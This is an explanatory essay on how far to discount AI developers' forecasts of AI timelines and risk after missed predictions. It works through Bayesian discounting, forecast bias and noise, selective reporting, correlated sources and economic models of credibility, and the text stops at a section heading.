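# How far to discount forecasts from AI developers and other interested parties after they lose credibility

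## What does it mean to discount a forecast?

AI developers publish many of the best-known forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. They know their own systems better than outsiders do, but they are also interested parties, meaning that they gain or lose depending on what their audience believes. People discount a forecast when they change their own estimate less than they would if they took the forecast at face value. Investors, legislators and newspaper readers do this all the time with developers' forecasts, mostly by intuition.

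In an invented example with illustrative numbers, the chief executive of an AI developer says that within three years her company's system will do the whole job of a software engineer. She sells the system, and three of her earlier forecasts, about other capabilities, came true one, two and three years late. Similar real cases are easy to find. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reports a new forecast from Elon Musk. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an unsigned tally of public predictions, lists as missed his earlier forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

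### Shifting the date, giving it less weight, ignoring it

Before the executive spoke, the audience had its own estimate, which statisticians call a prior. Suppose its best guess was eleven years, and it gave "within three years" a probability of 20 percent. If the audience thought she was as well informed as it was and had no stake in the forecast, it might average her three years with its own eleven and get seven.

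An organization that has reasons not to take a forecaster's date at face value can discount it in three ways. It can shift the date, reading "three years" as "five" because events have come two years later than she predicted, on average. It can leave the date alone but give it less weight, so that her forecast changes its own estimate only a little. Or it can ignore her forecast.

| What the audience does | How it reads "three years" | Weight on her forecast | New estimate |
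|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it at face value | 3 years | one half | 7 years |
| Shifts the date | 5 years | one half | 8 years |
| Gives it less weight | 3 years | one quarter | 9 years |
| Shifts it and gives it less weight | 5 years | one quarter | 9.5 years |
| Ignores it | any | none | 11 years |

Shifting suits a source with a steady error, just as a clock that always runs ten minutes fast is still usable if you subtract ten minutes. Oddly, an audience that had guessed four years should move its estimate slightly later when the executive says "three", because her "three" means five. The audience is still using her forecast, since it would have moved earlier if she had said "one". In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) suggested this type of correction for the leaders of real AI companies, whose "six months" over the previous year and a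 half was best read as six to eighteen months.

Ignoring a source differs from believing the opposite of what it says, and the likelihood ratio shows why. This ratio is how much more probable a statement is if the thing claimed is true than if it is false. Suppose the executive would make her claim 60 percent of the time if the capability were coming within three years, and 20 percent of the time if it were not. The ratio is 3, which raises the audience's estimate from 20 percent to about 43 percent (odds of one to four become three to four). If she would make the claim whatever her engineers told her, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20 percent. For the estimate to drop below 20 percent, the ratio would have to be less than 1, meaning she would be more likely to promise the capability when it was far off than when it was near. This could happen at a company with a weak product and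 an urgent need for cash, but the ordinary habit of promising good things regardless of the facts gives the audience no evidence either way.

Her record shows both bias and noise. Bias is the average amount by which a source's forecasts miss in one direction, here two years. Noise is the scatter around that average, here about a year either way. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, used the distinction to test road and railway planners' long-standing claim that poor data and poor models explained their wrong forecasts. Those causes alone should have produced errors that averaged near zero, but the errors did not. Bias is a reason to shift a forecast, and noise is a reason to give it less weight. The estimate of the executive's bias is uncertain because it rests on only three forecasts. It is probably also too low, because a capability that still has not arrived has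 no final delay to include in the average.

Probability forecasts should be calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about seven in ten of them occur.

People seem to make both kinds of adjustment without instruction. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) ran five experiments in which participants valued hypothetical used cars from a standard list price, an inspector's estimate, or both. The inspector was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral, and inspectors varied in how much they knew about cars. The participants' answers fitted a model in which they first corrected the estimate for bias and then weighted it. When the seller's friend said $500, they behaved as if thinking, "That means $470." The source's expertise mostly affected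 the weight. A friend's bias therefore mattered more when the friend was an expert, because correcting an estimate has little effect if the estimate gets little weight. Bias also affected the weight somewhat, as a skilled but partial source tended to get less weight than a skilled neutral one. The experiments describe what people do with a biased estimate, which is not necessarily what they should do.

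### Four ways an interested source goes wrong

A late forecast looks the same from outside whatever made it late. The causes differ, though, and so do the remedies.

Critics usually have deliberate exaggeration in mind. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes how promoters of large projects knowingly understate costs so that their project, rather than a competitor's, wins approval. The premier of New South Wales published a budget of seven million Australian dollars for the Sydney Opera House and hurried construction along so that no successor could stop it. The building ended up costing 102 million. When a forecast is deliberately exaggerated, somebody already has a better number, so the paper proposes transparency, accountability and better incentives, which are meant to get that number disclosed. Correcting by a fixed amount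 works badly against exaggeration, because the size of the exaggeration depends on what the source stands to gain this time, and a source that expects its audience to add two years to its forecast can take off two more.

A sincerely optimistic forecaster has no more accurate private estimate for readers to recover. Flyvbjerg retold a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. The team's expert on curricula was then asked how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team took eight years. The remedy in such cases is what Kahneman called the outside view, which means setting aside the details of the project and looking up how long comparable projects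 took. The record of those projects determines how far to shift the forecast. This method works poorly for things without precedent, and it is far from obvious which past technologies make a fair comparison for an AI that does an engineer's whole job.

How would one tell the sincere optimist from the exaggerator? *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) offers experience as a test: optimism is a credible explanation for people making their first or second forecast, and less so for people who have watched earlier ones fail. By that standard the executive, with three late forecasts behind her, has used up most of the benefit of the doubt. But the curriculum expert knew the dismal record of earlier teams and still took the same rosy view as his colleagues until someone put the question to him. Experience is some evidence against sincerity, and not very strong evidence. The two causes also mix. According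 to the son of the Opera House's architect, the published budget was an eighth of the real one, and the real one was then out by a factor of two. On that account most of the famous overrun was politics and the remainder honest error. (The architect took the blame for the overrun, so his son is an interested party too.)

Selective reporting can mislead even when every statement is true. Suppose the executive's company runs twelve tests on its new system and publishes only the four that improved. The audience shouldn't lower those four scores, because they are correct. But until it sees the other eight, it should treat the four as the best of an unknown number of results. Forecasters can also report their records selectively. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) recounts that the economic forecaster Roger Babson's predictions in the early twentieth century were not especially accurate,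 but that he did very well by advertising the ones that had come true.

Selection can bias a group's forecasts even when every member reasons honestly. Imagine that a hundred well-informed people guess when powerful AI will arrive, with errors scattered evenly around the truth, and that the ten with the earliest guesses start AI companies. The founders' average guess will be too early. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives some evidence that this happens. In one collection of predictions, the median person working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI Impacts (2015) also pointed out that people who expect AI to come late tend not to mention it, so their views aren't recorded as predictions.

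To correct for selection, readers can look for estimates from people the filter did not pick, for example in surveys, and count ten founders who agree as much less than ten independent opinions. Questioning the founders' honesty does not help. Some public evidence suggests they are sincere. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* collects statements that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk made about the dangers of very powerful AI before they had AI companies, though views they held early could still be mistaken. AI Impacts concedes another possible explanation for the two-decade gap, which is that the people closest to the work may expect AI sooner because they know more. If so, correcting for selection throws away good information. Todd's scoring lends this some support, since over the eighteen months he covered, company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too early,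 while those of most researchers and professional forecasters were too late. However, this is one writer's assessment of a short period of unusually fast progress.

### Motives and competence

A source can lose credibility because people no longer trust it to report what it knows, or because they no longer think it knows much. The textbook chapter *Credibility* traces this distinction between motive and knowledge back to Aristotle. The executive's missed dates damage trust in both her motives and her knowledge, and it matters in practice which is damaged more.

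An audience that doubts only her motives still believes that she has seen the internal test results. It should keep watching her closely, but pay more attention to what she does than to what she announces. For example, it can check whether her company keeps hiring software engineers, or what she tells investors when the law punishes false statements. It should also give substantial weight to any statement she makes against her own interest. If the audience has instead concluded that nobody in her position can foresee three years of research, this evidence doesn't help, because her forecast is a guess even if she is sincere. Big Technology, a newsletter on the industry, took roughly this view of AI employees who put the risk of human extinction at 10 percent or more. It accepted that many of them are sincere but called their percentages guesswork.

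Doubting a source's motives can also mean two things, because a biased source may still be honest. Science 2.0's *Fake news or just bias different from our own* reports an experiment in which a man recommended sending aid to a particular place. Participants who learned that he had once worked there found his advice less credible, although they still thought him trustworthy, expert and likeable. Wallace, one of the researchers, concluded that a biased but honest source at least helps people understand one side of an issue, whereas an untrustworthy one may never be much use.

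The critic Gary Marcus has focused mainly on forecasters' motives. In *Promises are cheap*, he wrote that technology executives lose nothing by making bold predictions, and he asked newspapers to print a forecaster's conflicts of interest and past record alongside each new forecast. Readers could then judge which way a forecast is likely to lean from the conflicts of interest, and see from the record how far past forecasts leaned and how much their errors varied. The record alone can't show whether the forecaster knew better at the time.

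### Timelines and risk estimates

All of this is easiest to apply to a timeline, a forecast of when some capability will arrive, because people can see when a timeline was wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's method for holding forecasters to account, as Harford summarised it, is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. The executive has given a deadline but not an objective measure, since people could still disagree in three years about what counts as "the whole job of a software engineer". Vaguer statements can't be tested this way at all. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence is arriving soon, which sets no deadline.

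Even forecasts with deadlines accumulate slowly. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) shows with simulated contests that 100 questions may not be enough to reveal the most accurate forecaster, and the executive has answered three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends asking many short-range questions about AI, with deadlines six to 24 months away, arguing that nobody can become calibrated on the arrival of AGI itself. It describes applying a short-range record to long-range questions as an unsolved problem.

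A risk estimate, such as a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, is harder to check. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to check it, and if it doesn't, that is only weak evidence about the estimate. If one forecaster said 10 percent and another said 1 percent, they gave a decade without the catastrophe probabilities of 90 and 99 percent, so such a decade favours the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Harford describes a project that partly addresses this problem by having AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, such as the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people can observe and which may be informative about the larger ones.

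Risk estimates also seem to be extremely noisy. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question. Experts' estimates may vary less. But without a record of misses, we can't calculate how far to shift a risk estimate, so any discount has to rest on arguments about motive and competence. People disagree even about whether a developer's interests push its estimates up or down.

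How far to discount the executive's three years therefore depends on how large a discount is warranted by her record, her stake and what she is in a position to know, and on whether somebody has already applied part of it. The audience may have got its eleven-year figure from an analyst who had heard the company's earlier promises and discounted them. Or the executive herself, embarrassed by three late forecasts, may have added two years before she spoke, in which case an audience that turns her "three" into "five" corrects for the same delay twice.

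## How is the right discount calculated?

The discount for a true-or-false claim depends on how likely the source was to make the claim even if it were false. For a predicted date, the discount depends on how far off the source's earlier dates were and how much those errors varied. The worked examples below use illustrative numbers, which nobody has measured for a real company.

### A yes-or-no claim

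The executive's claim that her system will do a software engineer's whole job within three years can be treated as a yes to a yes-or-no question. Before hearing it, the audience puts the probability that the claim is true at 20 percent. It thinks she is either an honest reporter or a promoter. An honest reporter relays imperfect evidence, so she says yes with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A promoter always says yes. The audience's trust that she will report what she knows is r, the probability that she is an honest reporter, which is separate from how much she knows, as described by the 0.8 and 0.2.

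If the claim is true, the probability of a yes is 0.8r from the honest reporter plus 1 − r from the promoter. If it is false, the honest reporter's part shrinks to 0.2r and the promoter's part stays the same. The likelihood ratio of a yes is therefore

(0.8r + 1 − r) / (0.2r + 1 − r)

To get the new estimate, the audience multiplies its prior odds by this ratio. A prior of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. If r is 0.5, the ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The odds then become 1.5 to 4, and the estimate rises to about 27 percent.

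| Probability that she is an honest reporter (r) | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Estimate after a yes | Estimate after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 42% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 21% | 6% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | a promoter never says no |

Even moderate distrust removes most of the effect of a yes. With a prior of 20 percent, a yes from a fully trusted source raises the audience's estimate by 30 points, but a yes from a source it trusts halfway (r = 0.5) raises it by only 7. This is because a yes is also evidence that the source is a promoter, who always says yes, whereas an honest reporter would say it only 32 percent of the time. After hearing yes, the audience should lower its probability that the source is honest from 50 to 24 percent. Its new estimate is the average of 50 percent (what it would believe if it fully trusted the source) and 20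 percent (what it believed before), with weights of 24 and 76 percent.

*The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2018) derives a similar average for voters who learn about a candidate from a pundit who may have altered the facts. If the pundit reports accurately with some fixed probability, and every alteration is equally likely, a suspicious voter's new belief should fall between her earlier belief and a trusting voter's belief. If what pundits publish is unrelated to what they know, she should not change her belief.

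Lost credibility thus returns the audience to its prior and no further. (A missed forecast lowers r, by an amount that depends on how often honest reporters miss as well.)

More surprisingly, the last column of the table is the same for any r above zero. Only an honest reporter ever says no, so the promoter drops out of the calculation and the ratio is always 0.2r/0.8r, or one quarter. The odds fall from 1:4 to 1:16, a probability of about 6 percent. An audience that has nearly stopped listening to the executive's promises should still react fully if she says the capability will not arrive in time.

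However, this result depends heavily on the assumption that promoters never say no. Suppose they say no 5 percent of the time, perhaps to lower expectations before a disappointing launch or to calm a regulator. With r at 0.5 this hardly matters, since a no still lowers the estimate to about 7 percent. With r at 0.1 the estimate falls only to about 12 percent, because a good share of the noes now come from promoters. Before giving a no full weight, the audience should check whether the speaker had a reason to want people to believe it.

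### A date

The executive's example in the previous section used assumed weights of one half and one quarter. We can derive a weight for the head of a different company, who has a worse record. The audience's prior for when some capability will arrive has a mean of 12 years from now and a standard deviation of 6, so they would not be surprised by anything from 6 to 18 years. He forecasts 3 years. His past forecasts have been 4 years too early on average (his bias), with a standard deviation of 4 years around that average (his noise).

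The audience first subtracts the bias, which turns his 3 years into 7. It must then decide how far to move from its own estimate of 12 years toward 7. If it puts weight w on the corrected forecast, its expected squared error is (1 − w)² × 36 + w² × 16, where 36 and 16 are the squared standard deviations of its own estimate and the corrected forecast. This is smallest when w is 36/52, or about 69 percent. The new estimate is 12 − 0.69 × 5, or about 8.5 years. The formula assumes that the two errors are independent, which is false if the audience based its 12 years partly on his earlier forecasts.

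Giving a forecast less weight is a poor substitute for subtracting its bias. If an audience left his date at 3 years and treated the 4 years of bias as extra scatter, the forecast's weight would fall to 36/68. But the estimate would be 7.2 years, more than a year too early, because it would still be pulled toward the uncorrected 3 years.

Suppose the audience no longer knows the bias exactly, and its figure of 4 years could easily be wrong by 3. The best correction is still 4, so the corrected forecast is still 7. But the audience must now add another 9 (3 squared) to the uncertainty, so the weight falls to 36/61, or 59 percent, and the estimate moves back to about 9.0 years. If the audience knew almost nothing about the bias and could be wrong by 12 years, the weight would be 36/196 and the estimate about 11.1. The audience can subtract a known bias without giving the forecast less weight,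 but uncertainty about the bias makes the forecast less useful however it is corrected. Even extreme uncertainty about the bias would only return the audience to its 12 years, as in the yes-or-no case.

If he forecasts the same event repeatedly and looks at the evidence afresh each time, the scatter averages out, but any unknown bias remains because it is the same in every forecast. With n such forecasts, the weight is 36/(45 + 16/n), which can never exceed 36/45, or 80 percent. So if he keeps saying 3 years, the audience's estimate cannot fall below 8 years. If he only repeats himself without looking at the evidence again, the weight stays at 36/61.

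### Estimating the bias from a record

The simplest way to estimate a bias is to average a source's past errors. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 1999) warned in a review of its own forecasts that a small average error can mean either that all the errors were small or that large ones cancelled out. An average can also hide a bias that changes with conditions. The Bank of Korea both sets the country's inflation target and publishes inflation forecasts. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, found that the bank tended to predict too much inflation when inflation was below its target and too little when it was above. These errors offset each other in an average, which may be why an earlier study had found no bias. Corrections based on past errors generally made the forecasts more accurate. An AI developer's bias might likewise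 be large when the company is raising money and small otherwise, and an average over both periods would be wrong for each.

The standard tool comes from Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. They plotted outcomes against forecasts and fitted a straight line:

outcome = a + b × forecast

If the forecasts have no systematic error, a is 0 and b is 1, and the test is whether the record is compatible with both values at once. If it isn't, putting a new forecast into the fitted line gives the corrected figure.

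The slope, b, measures how much the actual wait tends to rise when the forecast rises, which the average error doesn't show. If a developer always says "about three years" while the actual waits vary between two years and fifteen, his average error can easily be subtracted, but the slope will be close to zero. Like the promoter in the yes-or-no model, he then gives the audience no useful information, because the corrected forecast is just the average of the past waits, which they could have used without listening to him.

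Mincer and Zarnowitz applied the method to forecasts of the American economy made by business economists and others between 1953 and 1963. One group's forecasts of consumer spending averaged 287.6 billion dollars, against an actual 296.4 billion. This bias accounted for 76 percent of the group's mean squared error, so adding 8.8 billion to each forecast would have removed most of the error. For industrial production, the same group's bias accounted for under 2 percent and unpredictable scatter for 95 percent, which left almost nothing to correct. For business investment, its main systematic fault was a slope of about 0.6, so a forecast of 40 billion dollars should have been lowered to about 37.5 billion and a forecast of 25 billion raised to about 28.4 billion. The right correction for this group depended on what it was forecasting, which is a reason to be careful about using a developer's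 bias on, say, product launches to correct its forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

Such corrections also assume, as Mincer and Zarnowitz stated, that both the forecaster's method and the process behind the outcomes stay basically the same. Neither assumption holds for long with AI developers, because AI research has changed its methods every few years, and a chief executive who reads that people add four years to his dates can change what he says.

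The discount also depends on the number of forecasts, because even an unbiased forecaster will appear biased in a small sample. The first executive's three forecasts were all too optimistic, by two years on average. If her errors follow a bell curve, the usual 95 percent range for her true bias runs from about half a year too cautious to four and a half years too optimistic, so by this standard the three forecasts do not quite rule out that she is unbiased. For the second developer, whose noise is 4 years, two resolved forecasts would leave the bias uncertain by about 3 years (4 divided by the square root of 2), roughly the figure in the worked example. Reducing that uncertainty to one year would take sixteen forecasts.

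Estimating a slope as well takes more data. Mincer and Zarnowitz could detect some systematic errors with only ten or eleven annual forecasts because those errors were large compared with the scatter. Subtler faults require many more forecasts. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) describes simulations that used an extended version of the regression to detect whether a forecaster had ignored a useful piece of information. The test detected the fault a little over 60 percent of the time with 120 forecasts and above 95 percent of the time with 240. No AI executive has anywhere near 120 resolved forecasts about major capabilities. An audience therefore has to base much of its estimate of bias on similar forecasters elsewhere, and give the executive's forecasts less weight because of the remaining uncertainty.

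### Evidence that the source has selected

In both models, the source gives only a single word or number. Developers usually offer test results and demonstrations too, and they may have published only the best ones.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay that the site Read the Sequences reprints, proposed a simple case. A coin is weighted to land heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? Yudkowsky's answer was that it could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. It is easy to check this for three possible rules:

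- If he had picked those three flips before seeing any results, each head doubles the odds and the answer is 89 percent.
- If he always names three heads when he can find three, the answer is 59 percent, because he could usually have done so with either coin.
- If he names every head there was, the other seven flips were tails and the answer is 6 percent.

All three cases involve the same true sentence. The audience should therefore update on both the three heads and the fact that this speaker, with his habits, chose to say it.

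*Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of informal notes whose author rates their confidence as "unlikely", contains a calculation that can be applied to a company's test results. It supposes that arguments for a claim vary in quality, with an average of 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, and a standard deviation of 0.2. A clever advocate presents his best four, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. In the company's case, the arguments are test scores, the claim is that a capability is near, and the starting estimate is 20 percent. If the company ran only those four tests, the scores have a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, and the estimate rises to 37 percent. If they were the best four of six, the ratio is 1.29 and the estimate rises to 24 percent. If they were the best four of ten, the ratio is 0.40 and the estimate falls to 9 percent. All four scores are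 above average whether or not the capability is near, but in the last case six more tests produced nothing above 1.07, which would be unlikely if it were near.

This is an exception to the rule that the estimate should not fall below the prior. A promoter's bare yes cannot lower the estimate, because she would have said it in any case, but weak evidence can if she would have shown strong evidence had she had any. The audience needs some idea of how many tests the company ran, though, and usually has to guess. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a listener's belief should rise with each good point in such a presentation and then fall sharply when the speaker stops, because the listener then learns that there are no more.

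He also warned readers not to dismiss evidence they dislike by saying it was filtered. People who follow a dispute closely already know their own side's best arguments, so they have no reason to assume that more are hidden, and the other side's facts are still true. A sceptic who knows the published failures of AI systems well should still count a developer's published successes as evidence.

### Several sources with the same interest

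Suppose five executives from five companies all say yes, and the audience gives each a 50 percent chance of being an honest reporter. If their motives and evidence were all independent, the audience could multiply its odds by 1.5 five times, raising its estimate from 20 percent to about 65. But the companies sell similar products to similar investors, so their motives are probably not independent. In the extreme case, either all five are honest reporters or all five are promoters, with equal probability. Five honest reporters with separate evidence would all say yes 33 percent of the time if the claim were true and almost never if it were false. Five promoters would all say yes whether or not it were true. The combined likelihood ratio is then about 1.33, and the estimate rises only to 25 percent.

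This is less than the 27 percent that the audience would reach after hearing one executive. With ten executives, it would be under 22 percent. Honest people with imperfect evidence should disagree now and then, so when everyone with the same stake gives the same answer, their unanimity is a reason to suspect that the stake produced it. A single dissenter would remove that suspicion by showing that the group reports its evidence.

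Forecasts of dates are less extreme. If five developers share one uncertain bias and have separate noise, the calculation is the same as for one developer who makes five fresh forecasts. Their joint weight is 36/48.2, or about 75 percent, compared with 59 percent for one developer, and it stays below 80 percent however many developers are added. Forecasters can share an error without sharing a financial interest. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) tested a large collection of forecasts from surveys of economists since 1968 and found a strong common tendency to underestimate inflation. Averaging forecasts from more of those economists would have produced a steadier forecast that was still too low.

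Sources with opposed interests are much more useful. In Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives a version of the theory behind courtroom trials, in which every piece of evidence helps either the prosecution or the defence, so somebody has a motive to present it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the theory formally for information that the audience can verify. They found that a sophisticated audience that knows the parties' preferences may not need competition between them, because it can draw conclusions from what a party leaves out. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed audience, though it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. AI developers' interests are opposed on some questions and not on others. A company has good reason to expose a flaw in a rival's test results, but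 little reason to dispute the rival's claim that powerful AI is near, since that claim also helps sell its own product.

### Would AI companies say AGI is near whatever they believed?

Some critics argue that they would. In their view, a company that could go bankrupt if it fails to deliver AGI will never admit to doubts, and larger firms would keep quiet to protect their share price. In the first model, their claim means that r is zero. If they are right, a company's yes has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should be ignored.

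This is a sound reason for ignoring the forecasts, but it doesn't support the belief that AGI is far away, which needs separate support. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) argued that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within five years. A commenter, fergusq, put the prior for any single decade at well below 1 percent and saw little evidence to raise it. If that prior is half a percent, a completely trusted yes, with its likelihood ratio of 4, would raise it only to about 2 percent, and a worthless one would leave it unchanged. Someone who starts at 20 percent would end up between 20 and 50 percent. In this dispute the prior matters more than the honesty of AI companies, though the participants argued at length about whom to believe.

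David Mathers, another commenter, expected the companies to lie somewhat and also to sincerely overestimate their progress. He still gave their forecasts some weight, partly because the companies have an incentive not to overpromise so badly that nobody believes them again. Suppose the executive always says yes if the capability is near, but when it is not, fear of embarrassment stops her one time in ten. Her yes then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, which raises the estimate from 20 percent to about 22. If fear stops her half the time, the ratio is 2 and the estimate rises to 33 percent. So Mathers is right in principle, but how much weight the forecasts deserve depends on how often a developer has kept quiet because the claim would have looked foolish later. This probably happens less often when the deadline is distant, because the speaker may have left the company or sold her shares by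 then.

Concern for reputation does not guarantee honesty either. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who cares only about appearing well informed, and whose audience later finds out what happened. Even this expert typically does not want to report her evidence truthfully, and she can credibly convey only part of it. For example, she may shade a surprising finding toward what everyone expects, because a surprising forecast that turns out wrong would make her look ignorant. In a field where everyone expects rapid progress, this caution could lead her to forecast an earlier date than her evidence warrants.

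Mathers also took some reassurance from outsiders' willingness to invest large sums. Investors have their own money at stake, but if they rely on the companies' forecasts, their confidence partly repeats those forecasts, and the audience should treat the two as correlated sources.

The critics' claim can be tested. If r were zero, companies would push their forecasts back, or say that a capability was further off than people thought, only for tactical reasons. If a company did either while short of money, that would be strong evidence against the claim, at least for that company. The absence of such statements would be weaker evidence for the claim, because a company that sincerely expected AGI soon wouldn't make them either.

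### When to believe the opposite

Believing the opposite of what a source says makes sense only if she might be a third kind of source, an inverter, who says yes when her evidence points to no and no when it points to yes. If the executive might be an honest reporter, a promoter or an inverter, and her evidence is equally good in each case, the likelihood ratio of her yes is below 1 only when she is more likely to be an inverter than an honest reporter. The chance that she is a promoter weakens the effect of her yes but doesn't change its direction. Even if the audience thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she is an inverter, 10 percent that she is honest and 60 percent that she is a promoter, her yes lowers its estimate only from 20 percent to about 18.

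A developer is most likely to behave this way if it has a weak product and urgently needs cash, especially if successful companies keep quiet to avoid alerting competitors. An audience would need evidence of that pattern, such as a record in which bold announcements preceded failure more often than silence did. A record of forecasts that merely predicted progress too soon would not be enough.

Cohen and colleagues proved that a reversal can be rational under quite restrictive conditions. In their proof, a pundit's attack on a candidate can rationally increase a voter's support for that candidate if she knows that the pundit wants the opposite of what she wants, she is nearly certain that he has altered the facts, and he planned his message for a trusting audience. The last condition is doubtful for AI developers, who know that many people distrust them. A source that expects listeners to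 believe the opposite of what it says can simply say the opposite of what it wants them to believe.

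## How do models describe the loss and recovery of credibility?

The calculations so far estimated what one forecast is worth at a given r, the probability that the executive is an honest reporter. But r changes as her forecasts come due, and she knows that it does. Economists model this as a game between an informed adviser and an audience that decides how far to believe her. Their models differ on whether a source that lost trust through bold promises, as an AI developer might, can regain it with a promise that comes true.

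### Building trust in order to spend it

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an audience that does not know whether its adviser is a friend, who wants what the audience wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The adviser gives advice repeatedly, and the audience judges her by how reliable her earlier advice was. An enemy therefore has a reason to tell the truth for a while, so that the audience comes to rely on her. When a sufficiently important decision arrives, she exploits that trust by lying.

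The audience can't solve this problem by testing her on minor questions first. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and she reports truthfully on something small. If half of all enemies would have lied, the probability that she is a friend rises to 67 percent. If every enemy would have told the truth to save credibility for later, the probability stays at 50 percent. So a developer's accurate forecasts about next quarter's products are weak evidence of its honesty about when powerful AI will arrive, because a dishonest company would also want to get the small forecasts right.

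Sobel's adviser knows the truth, so a single false report proves that she is an enemy. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) makes the model more realistic by giving the adviser imperfect information. Its advisers are corporate insiders and market gurus who can profit by moving a share price. Honest advisers now make mistakes too, so a manipulator can mislead the public repeatedly without his false reports ever proving that he is dishonest.

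Suppose honest advisers are wrong 20 percent of the time. A manipulator with equally good information who reverses her report one time in ten will be wrong 26 percent of the time. Over twenty forecasts, she would make about five errors and an honest adviser about four, so an audience could not tell them apart. Benabou and Laroque concluded that when outsiders cannot easily verify whether insiders are truthful, restrictions on insiders' trading may be needed to protect the information in market prices.

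An audience with an unlimited record of a sender's claims would eventually learn the truth about her. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) cites an earlier result that a strategic sender loses her reputation for trustworthiness in the very long run. This helps little in judging a chief executive, who may make only a handful of important forecasts before leaving the job.

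### Three missed forecasts

The yes-or-no example includes honest mistakes, so it can show how quickly trust should fall. If r starts at 0.9, the odds are nine to one that the executive is an honest reporter. An honest reporter says yes to a false claim 20 percent of the time, and a promoter always does, so each yes that proves wrong divides those odds by five. r falls to about 0.64 after one failure, 0.26 after two, and 0.07 after three. Her next yes should then raise the audience's estimate only from 20 percent to about 21 percent.

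A successful forecast doesn't raise her credibility. If her first yes had come true, r would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.88, because an honest reporter says yes to a true claim only 80 percent of the time and a promoter says it every time. As the previous section showed, the yes itself lowers r, here from 0.9 to 0.74. When the claim comes true, r recovers to 0.88. Success therefore repairs most of the damage from the announcement but none of the damage from earlier failures.

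Only a forecast against her interest restores trust. A promoter never forecasts no, so a single no raises r from 0.07 to 1, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

That last number is not a literal estimate, and the other numbers depend on the assumptions too. The first results column in the table below uses the original assumptions. In the second, promoters report their evidence honestly half the time and say yes otherwise. In the third, promoters always say yes, but honest reporters are optimists who say yes to 60 percent of false claims.

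| What has happened | Original assumptions | Promoters honest half the time | Honest reporters optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One yes fails | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Two fail | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Three fail | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Three fail, then a yes comes true | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Three fail, then she says no | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |

If promoters are sometimes honest, the audience learns less from each miss or no about which type she is. Trust falls more slowly, and a single no restores only part of it. Losing trust also matters less, because even a promoter's word carries some information. With r at 0.25, a yes would still raise the audience's estimate of a new claim from 20 percent to about 30 percent.

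The third column is probably closer to how people in the AI industry see themselves. If sincere developers commonly expect too much too soon, three missed forecasts are to be expected from one of them, and r falls only to 0.66. The audience should still give her forecasts much less weight, because a yes from an honest reporter conveys little if she also says yes to 60 percent of false claims. To support an accusation of dishonesty, a critic needs some idea of how often honest people in the same position miss, as well as a list of missed dates.

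If promoters say "no" 5 percent of the time, the 1 in the bottom row of the first column falls to about 0.57 if the "no" proves correct and 0.25 if it proves wrong. Even a mistaken "no" raises trust, because honest reporters say "no" mistakenly more often than promoters say "no" at all.

### When a correct forecast does restore trust

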